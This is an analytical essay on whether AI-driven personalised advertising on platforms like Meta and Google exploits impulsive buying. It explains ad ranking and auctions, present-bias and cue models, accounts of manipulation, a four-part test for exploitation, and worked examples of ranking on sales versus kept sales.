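# Whether AI-personalised advertising exploits people's impulses: how to judge it and what the evidence shows

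## How an AI advertising system chooses what a person sees

Personalised advertising means choosing an advertisement using data about the person who will see it. The advertiser might be a shoe shop, and the user is the person who sees the advertisement. The platform is a company such as Google or Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) that gives users a free service and sells advertisers space in it. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, distinguishes personalised from contextual advertising, which depends on the page, the place or the time of day, so every reader of an article about running might get the same shoe advertisement. Meta (2026), which earns nearly all its money from advertising, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% on the year before.

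Advertising platforms have used machine learning for years to choose which advertisements people see. More recently, they have also begun using it to find the audience, set bids and write the advertisements, and some advertisements now appear beside chatbot answers. Zard notes that some critics claim the whole arrangement systematically exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what the models calculate.

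### One impression, from page load to sale

Suppose someone opens Instagram and scrolls towards an advertising slot. The platform has a fraction of a second to fill it. Each showing of an advertisement to one person is called an impression.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes what an advertiser does before an advertising slot becomes available. The advertiser first picks a business objective, such as website visits or app installations. It then describes the audience it wants by age, location, language or interests, or supplies a list of people who have already visited its site. This choice of who may see the advertisement is called targeting. Finally, the advertiser uploads the advertisement. When a slot becomes available to show someone an advertisement, the system gathers those whose audience includes that person.

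There can be tens of millions of candidate ads, too many to score carefully. A coarser system called Andromeda first cuts them to a few thousand, as Meta explained when it introduced the system in December 2024. Larger models then score the remaining ads.

Much of the work for that scoring happens in advance. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a model that processes thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases in order and compresses them into a stored string of numbers. At the moment of the impression, a second, faster model combines this summary with fresh signals about the person to score each candidate advertisement. According to Instagram's help page, the models may consider activity "on and off Meta technologies", so the history can include a visit to a shop's own website. Meta (2026) reports that its newest fast model, the Adaptive Ranking Model,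 has on the order of a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and returns a result in about a tenth of a second.

For each candidate advertisement, the system estimates the probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants if the advertisement appears. Meta calls this probability the estimated action rate. Sometimes the advertiser wants a click, and the share of impressions that end in one is the click-through rate. Often it wants a conversion, which is the action it is paying to obtain, usually a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation. An auction combines the probabilities with the advertisers' bids, and the app displays the winner. Scoring the eligible advertisements and picking one is called ad ranking.

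If the person taps the advertisement and buys, the shop usually reports the sale to the platform, through a piece of code on its checkout page or a direct link between servers. Each showing of an advertisement becomes a training example that combines the person's history, the advertisement and whether they bought. Most examples record no purchase (99 in 100 at a 1% conversion rate). Meta (2025) names the scarcity of clicks and conversions as a central difficulty in building its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, the large model behind advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Its engineers continuously update GEM with new data and transfer what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. The computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in twelve months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

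Engineers grade these models by how closely the predicted probabilities match what people went on to do. Meta's 2026 account of its sequence models uses normalised entropy, which divides the model's average prediction error by the error from predicting the average rate for everyone, so lower is better. Meta also judges the models by whether they increase clicks and conversions. It credits GEM with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025, and the Adaptive Ranking Model with a further 3% increase in conversions and a 5% increase in click-through rate among the Instagram users it served. These are the company's own figures, and they may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

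### The auction

Early search advertising sold places to whoever offered most. On GoTo.com, Zard recounts, the highest bidder came first in the list and the runner-up second. Meta's auction instead weighs each bid by the predicted response. The company has published the score in two pieces. Its 2023 fairness paper has the auction multiply the advertiser's bid by the estimated action rate and take the quality of the advertisement into account. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, engineers at Meta for the most part, write the total as a sum: the money value of the impression to the advertiser, plus a "quality bid" for the user's experience. Put together, that gives:

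total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + quality

The advertisement with the highest total value wins the slot.

Suppose two advertisements are of equal quality. Advertisement A bids $20 for a purchase, and the model estimates a 1.0% chance that this person will buy, so its score is $20 × 0.010 = $0.20. Advertisement B bids $12, but the model estimates a 2.5% chance, so its score is $12 × 0.025 = $0.30. B wins despite its lower bid. Over a thousand such impressions, A would be expected to produce 10 sales, worth $200 at its bid, and B 25 sales, worth $300. To overtake B, A would need a bid above $30, a quality score more than $0.10 above B's, or to be shown to someone more likely to buy. For a different user, or for the same user after another week of browsing, the two rates could be reversed.

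The quality term is the part of the score that represents the user's interests. According to Instagram's help page, it draws on feedback from people who view or hide the advertisement and on signs of poor quality, such as sensational language or clickbait. The page doesn't give any weights, so an outsider cannot tell from it how far a high action rate can make up for poor quality.

In Google's search auction, a bid is the most an advertiser will pay for a click, according to Google's *About Ad Rank*, whereas the $20 and $12 bids above were offers for a purchase. Google lists six factors behind the score but gives no formula for combining them. Its assessment of quality includes the expected click-through rate, the relevance of the advertisement and the usefulness of the page it leads to. The score also depends on the words the person has just typed and on their location, their device and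 the time of day. The search words matter for any argument about impulse because a person who searches has stated a wish, while someone scrolling through Instagram has not.

Google also requires ads to reach a minimum score. In its own example, seven advertisers score 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. The minimum is 40 to appear above the search results and 0 to appear at all, so two advertisers show above the results, two show further down and three don't show. Google differs less from Meta outside search. On the Display Network, Google's system for placing ads on other websites and apps, advertisers can choose to pay only for conversions, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

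### Targeting and delivery

Targeting determines who may see an advertisement, and delivery is the process by which the platform chooses who among them does see it. The actual audience can therefore differ from the eligible one. By about 2019, outside researchers had raised the concern that Meta's system showed advertisements disproportionately to particular groups even when the advertiser had asked for an extremely broad audience. Timmaraju and colleagues measure the gap as the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If the eligible audience is half women and half men, and men receive 60% of the impressions, the gap is 10%.

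Their remedy narrows the gap by adjusting the bids of housing advertisements in the auction. Meta adopted it across the United States after a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice. The platform can therefore steer delivery by something other than predicted response, though here it did so under legal pressure and for only one kind of advertisement.

According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer page last updated in June 2026, the system also uses the advertiser's goal to decide who sees an advertisement. If the goal is app installations, the advertisement goes to people more likely to install the app. Two shops could upload the same picture and choose the same audience but reach different people because one asked for link clicks and the other for purchases. Payment is set separately, so an advertiser can pay per impression and still have the system look for people likely to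 install the app.

### Campaigns that run themselves

Advertisers used to make most of these choices by hand. Meta's Advantage+ tools now automatically choose the audience, divide the budget, set the bids, place the advertisement across Meta's apps and create the advertisement itself. Meta had finished building this automation into the initial setup of sales, app and lead campaigns by the third quarter of 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*). On its earnings call for that quarter, Meta (2025) said advertisers were spending through its fully automated tools at an annual rate of more than $60 billion. Google's Performance Max works similarly. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some text and pictures, and Google's software sets the bids, chooses where the advertisements appear and combines the materials.

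Generated advertisements give the ranking system more options to choose from. In late 2024, Meta reported that more than a million advertisers had used its generative tools to make over 15 million advertisements in a month, and it estimated that businesses using image generation got 7% more conversions. Some newer models learn to write advertising text from records of what people clicked. A shop that once wrote one slogan for one audience can now enter dozens of variants, and the auction determines which one each person sees.

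Under full automation, the advertiser specifies little more than a country and an age limit, and the delivery system chooses who sees which ad. Quite possibly nobody working for the advertiser decided that a particular person should see a particular wording. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found organisations using or exploring AI to set campaign goals and to choose and optimise audiences. It held that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility for personal information by handing the campaign to an AI system.

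### Advertisements and unpaid posts

Most posts in an Instagram or Facebook feed are unpaid content, which software called a recommender system ranks for each person. People arguing about "the algorithm" often confuse this software with the system that chooses ads, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, describes how Facebook selects and orders unpaid posts. The software collects posts from friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model picks out roughly 500 of them. Further models predict, for example, whether the person will scroll past a post or how long they will stay on a website it links to, and a relevance score determines the order. Advertisers do not bid at any stage. Meta states in this description, and in its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers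 suggested posts from strangers, that advertisements in the feed do not come from the system described.

The systems that choose advertisements and unpaid posts are less separate in the data they use. GEM trains on how people respond to both, so watching running videos can raise the estimated action rate for shoe advertisements. The software may soon be combined too. On a 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described three giant models that run Facebook, Instagram and advertising, and said the company was working to combine them into one. Meta's engineers also foresee a single model that ranks both posts and advertisements. If the systems merge, an auditor will find it harder to tell whether an effect came from the choice of advertisements or of posts.

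### What the platform can and cannot observe

Meta's models learn from what people view and click, the advertisements they hide, the purchases that shops report and the other sites they visit. The models also infer information that people have not provided. The ICO warns that newer systems may combine conversations with behavioural data to infer things that a person has not disclosed and would not reasonably expect a system to work out.

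The record contains much less about how a purchase turned out. Instagram's list of inputs to the action rate and the quality score doesn't include refunds, returns or follow-up questions about whether buyers are glad they bought the product. Some disappointment may still be recorded, since an unhappy customer can hide or report the shop's next advertisement. But most people who regret a purchase probably do neither, and leaving a product unused sends no signal. For unpaid posts, Meta does use surveys. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes predictions based on user surveys alongside predictions based on behaviour. According to Zard, advertising of this kind developed on the premise that watching people reveals what they react to better than surveying them does.

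Two people might buy the same $80 shoes through the same advertisement, one after comparing pairs for a week and the other on a midnight impulse they regret by morning. A model that processes thousands of past events may well detect the difference in the histories leading up to the two sales. But it trains on the same outcome for both, one impression and one $80 purchase, so each sale raises the estimated action rate for the next person with a similar history.

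## Deciding what counts as exploiting an impulse

The two shoe sales look the same in the training data, so calling the midnight one exploitation requires a standard from outside the system. Neither the speed of the purchase nor the advertiser's success can serve as that standard, because people make plenty of good purchases quickly and informing a customer also raises sales.

An impulse is an urge to do something immediately, without having weighed it against one's other aims. A considered preference is what a person would choose with time, relevant information and attention to their longer-term aims. The two often agree, and economists have a simple model of how they diverge.

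### Present bias

In the model, a person gives full weight to whatever happens now and multiplies everything later by a fraction, β (beta). Economists call this present bias. Suppose a purchase brings pleasure worth 12 now and costs 18 later, when the card bill arrives and the money is no longer there for something else. With β = 0.6, the purchase looks like this at the moment of buying:

12 − (0.6 × 18) = 12 − 10.8 = +1.2

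So the person buys. A day earlier, the pleasure and the cost both lay in the future, and both got the lower weight:

0.6 × (12 − 18) = −3.6

So the same person would have judged the purchase a loss the day before. Their judgement changed because the pleasure became immediate while the cost was still in the future, not because they learned anything new or their tastes changed.

With a cost of 18, this reversal happens whenever the pleasure is worth between 10.8 and 18. The purchase looks good on both days above that range and bad on both days below it. Someone with a milder bias, say β = 0.7, would value the purchase at 12 − 12.6 = −0.6 and scroll on. All else equal, a model that predicts purchases accurately will estimate a higher action rate for the person with the stronger bias. The timing of payment also matters, because a buyer who feels the whole 18 at the checkout will value the purchase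 at 12 − 18 = −6 and won't buy, whatever the value of β.

Present bias differs from ordinary impatience. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) uses the same letter β for ordinary impatience, where the discount compounds and anything t periods away counts for β^t of its value. Viewing a choice from a day earlier shrinks every term by the same factor, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. A consumer who discounts this way may care little about next year, but never abandons a plan just because the day to carry it out has arrived.

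People also differ in how well they predict their own behaviour. In some versions of the present-bias model, people are "sophisticated" and foresee their own reversals, so they might delete a shopping app. In others, people are "naive" and expect to resist next time.

### Cues and gut reactions

The formula does not explain why the pull is stronger on some evenings, or after some sights and smells. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed an answer for addictive substances in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002). A person in a "cold" mode considers all the options and consequences, but in a "hot" mode consumes the substance whatever their underlying preferences. Cues that the brain associates with past use can trigger the hot mode, and they are more likely to do so the more someone has used. The theory in their *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004)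 rests on three premises: use among addicts is often a mistake, experience sensitises them to cues that trigger use, and they understand and manage this susceptibility.

The evidence for a gap between what addicts do and what they want comes largely from their behaviour. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that in 2000, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day while trying to, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Veterans who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed far less after coming home than other young male addicts did, plausibly because they met fewer familiar cues. Some addicts check into locked clinics or take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol physically unpleasant. It is hard to say that someone who goes to such lengths to remove an option simply likes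 it.

Bernheim and Rangel conclude that limits on advertising could help by suppressing cues. But their theory concerns substances that act directly on the brain's system for predicting rewards, and they say only that there is "some debate" about whether activities such as shopping can be addictive, so applying the theory to shoe advertisements is an analogy. A later theoretical paper, *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, defines cues more broadly, as seemingly irrelevant features of a situation that can trigger present bias, and lists advertising among its applications. The paper gives a reason to look for the effect in advertising, but no evidence of its size.

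Many writers describe the mind as two systems, a fast and automatic System 1 and a slow and reflective System 2. Zard uses this distinction to explain how advertisers might bypass conscious deliberation. Appealing to System 1 is a problem if the gut reaction leads people away from what they would choose on reflection, but it is not exploitative in itself. Gut reactions often lead to appropriate choices, as Bernheim and Rangel stress, and people with damage to the mechanism behind them struggle with even fairly simple decisions. Slow thinking also relies on the impressions and feelings that fast thinking supplies.

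### Manipulation and its neighbours

An advertisement for the $80 shoes informs if it gives the price and the weight. It persuades if it offers a reason that a runner can check, such as that the cushioning suits long distances. It deceives if it says that only two pairs remain when the warehouse is full. The legal scholar Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* that deception doesn't require a false statement. For example, a seller can truthfully offer an airline ticket at "just $199" and not mention fees that bring it to $299. Coercion works through force or threats, and the target usually knows exactly what is going on, but advertisements seldom coerce anyone.

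Manipulation is harder to define. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), contrasts it with both rational persuasion and coercion but finds no agreed definition.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. It typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. This definition fits advertising systems well, since people scrolling through Instagram can't see why a particular advertisement has appeared. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though they are obvious to the target. Advertising also uses open pressure, such as countdown clocks and repeated messages about an abandoned basket.

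Zard builds on the hidden-influence account, calling a practice manipulative if it targets someone and the company intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden, or disregards that it does. The more likely the practice is to exploit a weakness, the more manipulative it is. Everyone has a baseline of vulnerability, and a personal trait, a bad moment or an unequal relationship with the company can each add a layer. The layers are useful because an anxious person who has just lost a job may be at more risk than someone with only one of those problems. The grades of manipulation are less useful because all seventeen advertising practices on Zard's list come out as "highly" or "extremely" manipulative. The list includes any personalisation that the company doesn't disclose, which could cover both shoe sales. Zard offers the grades as analysis, not as a verdict that the practices are wrong.

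Sunstein's earlier work treats an influence as manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage or appeal sufficiently to people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This covers open pressure as well as hidden influence. It also fits one of Sunstein's puzzle cases, an advertisement for an expensive credit card that features a low introductory rate and happy, elegant people with their new purchases. The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply, because a toothpaste jingle engages almost no reflection, yet few people would call it manipulation.

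In 1996 Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. By 2025 he had widened his account to define manipulation as inducing a mistake, such as akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. The purchase at +1.2 is very close to akrasia. Philosophers still disagree about whether all manipulative pressure works through akrasia, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

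An auditor does not have to settle the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and examine that. With impulse, the objection is that the advertising uses a gap between what attracts people now and what they would choose on reflection.

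### The four-part test

An advertising system exploits an impulse when all of the following hold:

1. Divergence: what the person feels drawn to do now differs from their considered preference.
2. Mechanism: the advertisement changes what the person does by working through that difference.
3. Selection: the system chooses advertisements, people or moments in a way that favours this effect.
4. Loss: the person ends up worse off by the standard of their own considered aims.

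Divergence can arise through present bias or cue-triggered choice. The mechanism condition requires that the influence make use of a weakness, an element common to Noggle's account and that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. The selection condition rules out bad luck, as when the smell from a bakery tempts a dieter who happens to walk past, because the bakery did not pick the dieter out. The loss condition makes the test narrower than most accounts of manipulation, because a person can benefit from being manipulated and still have a grievance. Someone may object to that treatment on other grounds without calling it exploitation.

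To establish divergence, a researcher can compare what people choose in the moment with what they choose a day ahead or when shown the full cost. Attempts to quit and self-imposed blocks are also evidence of divergence. Regret is weaker evidence, however researchers measure it, because a buyer who deliberated for a week will also regret buying shoes that fall apart.

Finding out whether an advertisement works through impulse requires an experiment. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, which sees no advertisement, 2% buy a $60 gadget. In the second, which sees an advertisement for it late at night, 5% buy it, so the advertisement has added 3 percentage points. The third group sees the same advertisement but can't pay until the next morning, and 2.5% buy. The delay has removed most of the added sales, as one would expect if they depended on impulse. But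 some people may just have forgotten, so the researchers should also send a reminder in the morning. If the sales come back, forgetting was the better explanation.

To test for selection, an auditor needs records of who saw what and when, or an experiment that changes the system's objective and tracks how delivery shifts. The model can select for impulsiveness without a variable labelled "impulsive", because a history of late-night purchases can act as a proxy. But that history may also show that the person likes the product, so the auditor has to compare people who buy it equally often at calmer times and check whether the system still shows the ad more often to those prone to lapses.

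Loss should be measured against what would have happened without the advertisement. A gambler who would have staked the same money on a rival site has lost nothing extra because of it. Small sums can matter if they recur. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana show mathematically that consumers who must cover algorithm-driven impulse spending can run out of money early even if they otherwise plan rationally. They assume this spending rather than measure it, so their result does not show whether the advertising causes it.

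All of this evidence has to concern the same advertisements and much the same people. If one study finds that gamblers regret their bets and another finds that better targeting sells more shoes, the two studies together don't show exploitation in either market.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

An automated campaign may target the midnight buyer without any person having chosen to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as purchases. The algorithm could easily end up using influences that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

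Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that it does. Sven Nyholm prefers the term "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk argues that carelessness is enough, because a manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person any reason to go along. Zard combines the hidden-influence account with Klenk's and applies the result to "lookalike" audiences, which software assembles by finding people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The software might match people on typing patterns that happen to accompany anxiety, and so reach anxious people even though nothing in the software represents anxiety.

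The four-part test does not seem to require intent. The buyer loses the same money whether or not an engineer foresaw that the system would target weak moments. When a con man picks a victim because the victim is lonely, his intention makes the encounter more than an accident. In a trained system, the selection process does the same without anyone intending it. If sales in weak moments raise the scores for similar moments, and the scores determine who sees the advertisement next, then the weakness is part of the reason the advertisement arrived.

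We can decide whether exploitation occurred before deciding whom to blame for it. The best argument for requiring intent is fairness to the company, since nobody can foresee every pattern that a model with a trillion parameters will pick up, but that argument is about blame. A company that had no warning is less to blame than one that read an audit and carried on. A company that could have checked but never did is somewhere in between, and Klenk's idea of carelessness describes it well. Whether the law requires intent, and of what kind, is a separate question.

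### Hard cases

Suppose a delivery app advertises a burger to a hungry person at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar example, in which the smell of a barbecue makes someone hungry and turns their thoughts to food, and they point out that such mental shortcuts need not lead to mistakes. A nurse who missed dinner on a late shift would, if asked at noon, have approved of ordering the burger. Her case involves no divergence and so no exploitation, however well the app timed the advertisement. Another customer has resolved to stop ordering at night and has deleted the app twice. This case does involve divergence, and the verdict depends on whether the advertisement worked by making the customer stop thinking about the resolution and whether the system showed it because of earlier lapses. One $25 order is a small loss, but thirty cost $750. A rule based only on the time of day would treat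 both customers the same and so misjudge one of them.

A free-bet offer to someone trying to stop gambling is a much clearer case. A person who has blocked betting sites or joined a self-exclusion scheme has recorded a considered preference not to gamble. The offer may act as a cue, a history of betting would probably raise the estimated action rate, and the loss is financial. An investigator still has to show each of these things. If the bookmaker runs the same offer on television for everybody, it isn't selecting people in the way the test requires, though the offer may do just as much harm.

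The gambler may also see the offer and resist, and so lose no money on a bet. Zard distinguishes manipulation, which has to succeed, from a manipulative practice, which only has to be likely to succeed. A regulator could use this distinction to treat sending betting offers to people who have excluded themselves from gambling as a risk of exploitation, without waiting for anyone to lose money.

A shop might remind a customer that their contact lenses are about to run out. The message is personal and carefully timed, it relies on people's tendency to forget, and the customer may not know how the shop worked out the date. On Zard's scale, the undisclosed personalisation would make the reminder highly manipulative. But it does not meet the mechanism condition, because it moves the customer towards what they already wanted. If the link leads by default to a more expensive brand, the reminder is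 still harmless, but the default needs a separate test.

Finally, someone sees an advertisement for a concert that evening, buys a $40 ticket within seconds and has a wonderful time. If the later cost is 10 instead of the 18 in the earlier example, the purchase looks worth 12 − 6 = +6 at the time and 0.6 × (12 − 10) = +1.2 the day before. Both values are positive, so the buyer's impulse agreed with their considered preference.

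A buyer who would have refused the day before but is glad of the purchase afterwards is harder to judge. If they would have refused only because they had never heard the band, they lacked relevant information, and the refusal was not their considered preference. But people also like to justify what they have already paid for, and gladness that comes from doing so proves little. An auditor who can't tell which explanation applies should leave the case undecided.

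### Whose preference it is

All this requires someone to judge what a person would prefer on reflection, and whoever judges may simply disapprove of the purchase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire argues that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call marketing practices manipulative because the two economists find consumers' resulting choices irrational. Sunstein reports the related objection to paternalistic coercion that people know best what suits them, can learn from their errors, and may even have a right to err.

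One reply to the worry about paternalism is that considered preference refers to the person's own aims. A smoker who has tried and failed three times to quit is acting against a considered preference, but a contented smoker who has never wanted to stop is not, however unhealthy the habit. A finding of exploitation also does not mean that anyone should forbid the purchase. Bernheim and Rangel place a high value on policies that help people regulate themselves without compulsion, but their theory also leaves a possible role for criminalisation, so the worry does not go away entirely. People's right to make mistakes surely covers impulsive purchases, but it is much less clear that it covers a company's freedom to use software to find the moments when people make them.

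A deeper version of the objection is that nobody has shown why a person's calm judgement should take priority. In the model, a person planning a day ahead weighs pleasure and cost equally, but this is an assumption and doesn't prove that planners are wise. Some people plan too austerely and would live duller lives if they always kept to their plans, so an earlier plan shouldn't settle the matter alone. The case for divergence is strong when the plan beforehand, the choice with the full cost in view and the judgement afterwards all agree. When they conflict, an auditor has no good basis for finding exploitation.

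No preference can be observed directly, so the objection that considered preferences are unobservable applies equally to every other kind. A click is only evidence of a preference, and quit attempts, blocks and choices made in advance are evidence too. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* derives testable predictions by combining what people choose with other kinds of data. An auditor also doesn't need to know what each individual prefers. A randomised delay might show that about 400 in every 1,000 buyers would have declined by the next day, without showing which 400.

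The more serious problem is that people leave this evidence only if they foresee their own lapses and delete the app or join the exclusion scheme. Naive buyers expect to resist next time, so they leave no such record. An audit that counts only blocks and self-exclusions will miss these buyers, who may well be losing the most.

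## Checking whether the system's objective rewards impulse

Buyers who don't foresee their own lapses leave little evidence of them, so an auditor may do better to start with the system and ask what its objective rewards. The usual argument that it rewards impulse runs like this:

1. The system shows people the advertisements it predicts they will respond to.
2. An impulsive response and a considered one look the same in the data the system learns from.
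3. Some advertisements, people and moments produce more responses because they produce more impulsive ones.
4. The system will therefore favour those advertisements, people and moments, even though nobody intended it to.

If the argument works, it establishes the selection condition of the four-part test. It does not establish loss, and it depends on the assumption that some advertisements work through impulse. Every step is also open to a reasonable objection.

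### Predicting a sale and causing one

One objection to the claim about predicted response is that the auction's quality term could keep a manipulative advertisement out of the slot, but outsiders don't know how much weight the auction gives that term.

A less obvious objection is that predicting a sale differs from causing one. Suppose a runner who already has the $80 shoes in an online basket has a 5.0% chance of buying them with the advertisement and a 4.8% chance without it. For someone scrolling idly, the chances are 2.0% and 0.5%. The advertisement adds 0.2 percentage points for the runner and 1.5 for the idle scroller, but a system that ranks people by predicted response scores the runner higher. The shop then spends much of its money on someone who had more or less decided to buy, which is wasteful but doesn't exploit anyone.

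The system's objective probably rewards impulse more when a platform trains its models on the sales that advertisements cause, rather than on all sales. The platform can measure those sales by withholding advertisements from a random group (a holdout test). Advertisers reasonably prefer this because they don't want to pay for sales they would have made anyway. But it also directs advertisements towards people whose decisions they can change. Some of these people are impulsive, while others had never heard of the product.

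### Whether the data can separate impulse from intention

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) say a platform can misread its users like a host who sees that the guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although some of them were hoping the bowl would go away. They then model a person watching a stream of items such as short videos. The person's considered self gets value from the videos until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest video, and if that one appeals, the person goes on to the next whatever the considered self wants. The paper calls this pull "moreishness".

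Let each video be worth 3 to the considered self while its interest lasts, and let the time each video takes be worth 1. After each video, the considered self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self pulls the person into another with probability p. On average:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (3 − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The last term in each line covers the videos the person watches after losing interest. Each one subtracts 1 for the time spent and adds no value.

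| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as the viewer will tolerate | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

Holding the person's interest for longer and adding moreishness each raise viewing from two videos to four. The first doubles the person's benefit and the second halves it, but a platform that counts only videos can't tell which has happened. If the platform keeps adding moreishness, viewing climbs to six videos and then drops to zero, because the person decides that visiting is no longer worthwhile. That drop depends on the person foreseeing what a visit will be like, and a naive user would presumably keep visiting and end up worse off.

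The platform in this model makes this mistake even though it is trying to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in that reordered a feed for the user's own good would face the same difficulty if it could observe only their behaviour. They also show that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when no content strongly tempts people to keep watching and all of it has about the same value. Their model covers viewing, not shopping, and people have more reason to stop and think before spending $80 than before watching another video. The result therefore seems to carry over best to small purchases that take one tap.

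One objection is that real records contain much more than a count of videos or sales. Luo, Xv and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, studied display advertising on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app owned by Alibaba. Users who often bought after clicking also paid sooner, and users with high refund rates asked for refunds sooner, so timing carries information about how a purchase will turn out.

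Quick purchases are hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues suggest that people who pay quickly may have stronger intent, and their proposed training method gives quick purchases more weight than slow ones. It would give the same extra weight to a midnight impulse purchase as to a quick purchase by someone who knew exactly what they wanted. The method also predicts refunds, but this corrects the error only if the buyer returns the product. To learn what a quick purchase means, someone has to ask the buyers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys in this way, to check what behavioural data mean. Surveys are difficult to rely on alone because they generally yield far less data than observation does.

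### Ranking on sales and on kept sales

Suppose two advertisements are of equal quality and each advertiser bids $20 per sale. Advertisement A sells to 1.0% of viewers, who return 5% of what they buy. Advertisement B sells to 1.6%, who return 45%. Ranked on sales, B wins easily:

A: $20 × 0.010 = $0.20

B: $20 × 0.016 = $0.32

Ranked on the sales that buyers keep, A wins:

A: $20 × 0.010 × 0.95 = $0.190

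B: $20 × 0.016 × 0.55 = $0.176

Over a thousand impressions, B makes 16 sales and A makes 10, but buyers keep an average of 8.8 purchases from B and 9.5 from A.

The order changes only because B's return rate is so high. B would still win on kept sales if that rate were below about 41%. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained and tested the model in *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* on 11 days of records from an Alibaba recommender system. Buyers in those records got refunds on 0.61 million of 3.75 million purchases, or about 16%. At that rate B would score about $0.27 and win comfortably. Counting returns will therefore change the ranking in extreme cases but not in most others.

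Ranking on kept sales is practical. Alibaba has deployed the model of Zhao and colleagues in one of its recommender systems, where it multiplies the predicted chance of a purchase by the predicted chance that the buyer keeps it. In a seven-day test, it raised the rate of kept purchases by 5.21% compared with a simpler model that also predicted kept purchases, so the figure doesn't show how much a platform would gain by switching its objective from sales to kept sales. An auditor with access to returns data could apply the same calculation to past auctions and list the advertisements that won when ranked on sales but would have lost when ranked on kept sales.

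Advertisers might make the correction themselves. If a kept sale is worth $20 to both, A should bid $19 per sale and B only $11, and the ordinary auction then gives the same scores as one based on kept sales. B will continue to bid $20 if it doesn't trace returns to its advertising, or if a kept sale is worth $36 or more to it.

Returns are also a poor measure of impulse. People return shoes that don't fit, however carefully they chose them. A buyer who returns an impulse purchase gets the money back and loses little. Buyers who regret a purchase but keep it lose the most, and a system that ranks on kept sales counts those purchases as successes.

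### Whether impulse produces more sales

The claim about impulsive responses holds only if impulsive buyers raise total sales. The model adds impulsive and considered sales together, so an advertisement that sells to 0.9% of viewers after thought and 0.1% on impulse will beat one that sells to 0.3% after thought and 0.6% on impulse.

Impulse probably raises the total in some cases. A person with stronger present bias is more likely to buy, all else equal. The research that Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana review links countdown timers and low-stock alerts to quick purchases with little deliberation, and buy buttons inside social media apps to more impulsive buying.

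In the Taobao data, however, products with higher conversion rates (the share of clicks that end in a purchase) generally had lower refund rates, so a system that favoured the better sellers would on the whole favour products that people kept. The refund rate rose again only among products with the very highest conversion rates. Luo and colleagues also found, in a sample of three days, that conversion rates fell substantially between midnight and 4 a.m. Some people may still buy on impulse at midnight, but these figures give no general reason to expect a model that predicts purchases to favour those hours.

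These are averages, so a minority may still buy more when tired. The comparison is also between different products, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the same product sells better to similar people at a weak moment. Still, the averages are evidence against the common assumption that whatever sells best must be appealing to impulse.

A system that maximises response will favour impulse wherever impulse raises response, but it will also favour a good product, a fair price or a well-matched customer wherever those do. Whether better prediction leaves people worse off depends on which of these raises response more. Two economic models cover conditions that make this harm more or less likely.

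### Products that look better than they are

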